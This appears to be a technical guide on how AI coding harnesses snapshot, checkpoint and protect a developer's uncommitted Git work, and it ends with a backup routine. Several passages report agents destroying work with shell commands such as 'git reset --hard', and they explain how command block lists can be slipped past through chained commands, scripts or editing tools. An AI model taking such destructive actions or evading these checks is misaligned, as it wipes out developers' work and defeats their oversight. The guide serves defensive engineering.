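A harness can save the same text without adding anything to the branch. OpenAI's *ghost_commits.rs*, source code from a 2025 version of Codex, does it with a temporary index. In simplified form, the program runs these commands:

```
export GIT_INDEX_FILE=<temporary file>
git read-tree HEAD
git add --all
git write-tree
git commit-tree <tree> -p HEAD -m "codex snapshot"
```

The first line makes Git use the temporary file instead of the developer's index. `git read-tree` fills it with the files from HEAD, and `git add --all` updates it with everything now on disk, including untracked files. `git write-tree` saves the result in the object database as a tree, Git's record of a directory. `git commit-tree` wraps the tree in a commit that no branch points to.

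After these steps, `git status` prints the same five lines as before, and `src/api.py` is still marked `MM`, so the agent can read all the evidence. The snapshot, however, contains only the version of each file on disk. It omits any staged version that differs from the one on disk, and it omits ignored files unless the harness names them.

Codex no longer makes these snapshots. OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2026) shows that the company removed them on April 27, 2026. An earlier commit to the Codex code, OpenAI's *chore*, had already taken the `/undo` command out of the menu. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a user asks for the command back and reports being referred to Git commits or to having Codex undo its own work. Having Codex do it is risky on a dirty working tree, because even GPT-5.5 often failed to preserve the user's work in OpenAI's reversion tests.

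OpenCode, an open-source agent, still takes hidden snapshots. According to OpenCode's *Snapshots*, the agent takes one before and one after each step by the model, and stores both in an object database separate from the developer's repository. It compares the two and records which files changed. When a user rolls back, OpenCode restores only those files.

This catches changes the agent makes with shell commands, but it probably also catches anything the developer saves during the step, which a rollback would then undo. OpenCode warns that a rollback can overwrite current edits to an affected file, and recommends committing or backing up important work before using `/undo` on a dirty working tree.

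Docker's agent uses a similar separate repository. According to Docker's *Snapshots*, the feature is off by default. Both systems leave out ignored files and new files larger than 2 MiB, and they cover only the directory where the agent is working. An agent that starts in `src/` would have no snapshot of `tests/test_export.py`.

Snapshots can also be slow enough that people turn them off. kanaka reports that OpenCode spent two and a half hours on a small change to a program with about 1 GB of downloaded dependencies. With snapshots disabled, the same task took less than a minute. The size limit may help with large files, but a directory of many small generated files would still need an ignore rule.

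### Checkpoints in the harness

Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each user prompt, but it copies only files that its editing tools change. Anthropic states that checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands, and that rewinding usually doesn't restore edits by subagents. The lack of tracking for shell commands is a serious gap, because the agents in the reported cases destroyed work mostly by running Git commands in a shell.

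Suppose Claude Code edits `src/api.py` and later runs `git restore .`. Claude Code saved a copy of that file before its first edit, so a rewind can bring back the half-written error branch. It never edited `src/auth.py`, so it has no copy of the debug print. Anthropic describes the same limit in its software kit for building agents, where a rewind can't undo changes made to a file by a command such as `sed -i` unless an editing tool had also changed that file.

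Vogel and Kiuna's *Never lose your way* explains that Amazon's coding tool Kiro can likewise restore only files its agent modified in the session. Kiro restores each file completely, so any edits the developer has made to it since the checkpoint are also lost.

GitHub has recently moved in this direction with Copilot CLI. In June 2026, GitHub described snapshots of the whole workspace that also restored the staging state, which most of these systems don't keep. But a rewind reverted all of the developer's own edits since the snapshot and deleted every file created after it, and GitHub warned that users couldn't undo this. In an August copy of the documentation, GitHub describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed. This is less likely to delete the developer's latest notes, but it may not recover notes that a shell command deleted.

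| Harness | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | files its editing tools change | most shell changes and subagent edits; files only the developer edited |
| Kiro | files the agent modifies | all other files |
| OpenCode | tracked files and smaller untracked files in the active directory | ignored files, untracked files over 2 MiB, other directories |
| Docker Agent | the same, once enabled | ignored files, new files over 2 MiB, other directories |
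| Copilot CLI (June 2026) | the whole workspace | files over 10 MB; any step that changed more than 500 files |

The harness doesn't change the files or the index when it saves a checkpoint, so the agent keeps its evidence of the developer's work. Restoring a checkpoint is more likely to cause confusion. *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* describes a known bug in Cursor in which the conversation returns to an earlier point but the files stay modified. The agent's edits are then on disk but not in the conversation, so the agent could easily mistake them for the developer's work. The suggested workaround is to commit before a big session and roll back with `git checkout -- .`, but the rollback would also discard any unstaged edits the developer had made since the commit.

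### Linked worktrees

A linked worktree protects the developer's files without copying them, because the agent works in another directory. Running `git reset --hard` there doesn't change the developer's index or files. But all the worktrees of a repository share one stash, so the agent could still drop a stash entry that the developer made.

A new linked worktree normally starts from a commit, so it contains none of the developer's uncommitted export work. The agent might notice the branch name `feature/csv-export`, write its own export, and leave the developer with two versions to reconcile.

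The Codex app can avoid this. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, the user chooses a starting branch, and Codex applies any uncommitted changes on that branch to the new worktree. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these include untracked files or whether staged changes stay staged. In the example, losing the untracked files would be worse than losing the staging, because the agent would see an unfinished error branch without the test and the note that explain what the error branch should return.

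The agent can check by running `git status --short` in the new worktree and comparing the result with the original five lines. If `src/api.py` has an `M` only on the right, the staged division is gone. If there are no `??` lines, the untracked files are missing. A developer can also carry everything over by hand, from the top directory of the repository:

```
git worktree add --detach ../export-agent
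git diff --cached --binary | git -C ../export-agent apply --index
git diff --binary | git -C ../export-agent apply
git ls-files -z --others --exclude-standard |
  tar --null -T - -cf - | tar -xf - -C ../export-agent
```

The second line applies the staged changes to both the index and the files in the new worktree. The third applies the unstaged changes only to the files, which recreates the `MM`. The last command copies the untracked files but not the ignored ones. According to OpenAI, Codex's Handoff feature, which moves a conversation and its code between the original directory and a worktree, also leaves ignored files behind.

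Even a complete copy shows the work only as it was when the copy was made. If the developer changes the error format in the original directory an hour later, the agent won't see it. The developer's edits can't collide with the agent's during the session, but someone has to combine the two sets of edits at the end.

Codex also deletes old worktrees automatically. By default, it keeps the 15 most recent worktrees it manages. Before deleting a worktree, it saves a snapshot of the work, which it offers to restore when the user reopens the conversation. Worktrees the user has made permanent are exempt.

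### Cloud clones

OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in isolated containers that cannot access the user's system, so the agent can learn from unfinished work only if the developer sends it to the container.

The `/delegate` command in GitHub's Copilot CLI hands a session to GitHub's cloud agent. According to GitHub, Copilot first asks to commit any unstaged changes to a new branch as a checkpoint. The cloud agent can then read these changes, and the developer has a copy of them on another machine. But the changes arrive as a commit, so the agent can't tell which of them the developer considered ready.

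The commit also sends the debug print to a server, where colleagues may see it. A developer whose untracked files include credentials, as Kunze's did, should check what the commit contains before agreeing to it.

### Approving and blocking commands

If a harness blocks `git reset --hard`, everything stays where it was, including the division between staged and unstaged changes, so the agent keeps all its evidence. But blocking the command doesn't back up the work, so a single command that gets past the block can still destroy it.

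Command rules can fail to protect uncommitted work in several ways. A rule that approves anything starting with `git status` would also approve `git status && git restore .`, unless the harness checks each part separately. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) includes preparation for such a check in Codex, with a separate approval for each command in a chain. A harmless-looking command such as `make clean` can also run a script that contains a Git command. And an agent that can't run `git restore` can still overwrite `src/api.py` with its editing tool.

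A sandbox that limits which directories the agent can write to doesn't protect uncommitted work, because that work is usually in the directory the agent needs to edit. Automatic approval removes the developer's check on commands. GitHub cautions that with `--allow-all-tools`, Copilot can run any shell command the user can, without asking first. Manual approval works only if the developer reads the command, which Gaubert had stopped doing by the time he lost his worktrees.

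Block lists also tend to concentrate on commands that delete text. But `git add -A`, `git reset` without options and a plain `git stash pop` can erase the record of what the developer had staged without changing any file on disk. A harness meant to preserve this evidence should ask before the agent changes the index, or at least before it stages a file that already has staged changes.

### Three safeguards in the example

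Suppose the agent finishes the error branch, then makes a mistake and runs `git reset --hard` followed by `git clean -fd` in its working directory. The table shows what each safeguard would have preserved of the developer's original work, and what the agent could have read when it started:

| Safeguard | What survives | What the agent could read |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's commit before editing | the route and error branch in a commit; the edit to `src/export.py` as a dangling blob | everything |
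| Hidden snapshot like Codex's | the text of all five files, without the staged division | everything |
| New linked worktree from HEAD | everything, in the original directory | committed code and the branch name |

With Aider's commit, the debug print, the test file and the notes are gone. Before the commit, the agent can see that the route is staged and the error branch isn't. An agent that starts the next day sees one commit and has to read the code to find out that half of it is unfinished.

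The hidden snapshot is the best of the three for an agent that has to continue the developer's work, though it would be better if it also recorded the index. The new linked worktree preserves the most but gives the agent the least information, so it suits a task unrelated to the export, such as looking at the login bug on `main`.

### A routine that protects the work and keeps it readable

Git can save the staged division without changing any files. `git stash create` builds the same kind of commit as `git stash`, but it leaves the working tree alone and doesn't add an entry to the stash. It doesn't include untracked files, so those need a separate copy. A developer or a harness can run the following from the repository's top directory before the agent starts:

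```
name=$(date +%Y%m%d-%H%M%S)
backup=~/agent-backups/$name
mkdir -p "$backup"
git status --short > "$backup/status.txt"
git diff --cached --binary > "$backup/staged.patch"
git diff --binary > "$backup/unstaged.patch"
git ls-files -z --others --exclude-standard |
  tar --null -T - -cf "$backup/untracked.tar"
git update-ref "refs/agent-backups/$name" "$(git stash create)"
```

The agent should read the status, both diffs and the relevant untracked files before it edits anything. The saved patches let it check later which lines were there at the start, even if its context no longer contains them. The last command names the snapshot so that garbage collection doesn't delete it. An ordinary `git push` doesn't upload the snapshot.

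If the agent then runs `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd`, these commands bring back the original five status lines, with the time of the backup in place of `<name>`:

```
git stash apply --index refs/agent-backups/<name>
tar -xf ~/agent-backups/<name>/untracked.tar
```

The second command overwrites any newer versions of the untracked files, so it is worth checking for those first.

`git stash create` fails during an unresolved merge, which the agent should sort out with the developer before doing anything else. If no tracked file has changed, the command prints nothing and there is no stash commit to name, so the copy of the untracked files is enough.

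The backup routine misses ignored files, so a developer who needs `config/local.json` has to copy that file by name. The routine also misses anything saved after it ran. A harness can run it again before each turn to include the developer's edits between turns, and can delete old backups once the developer has committed the work.
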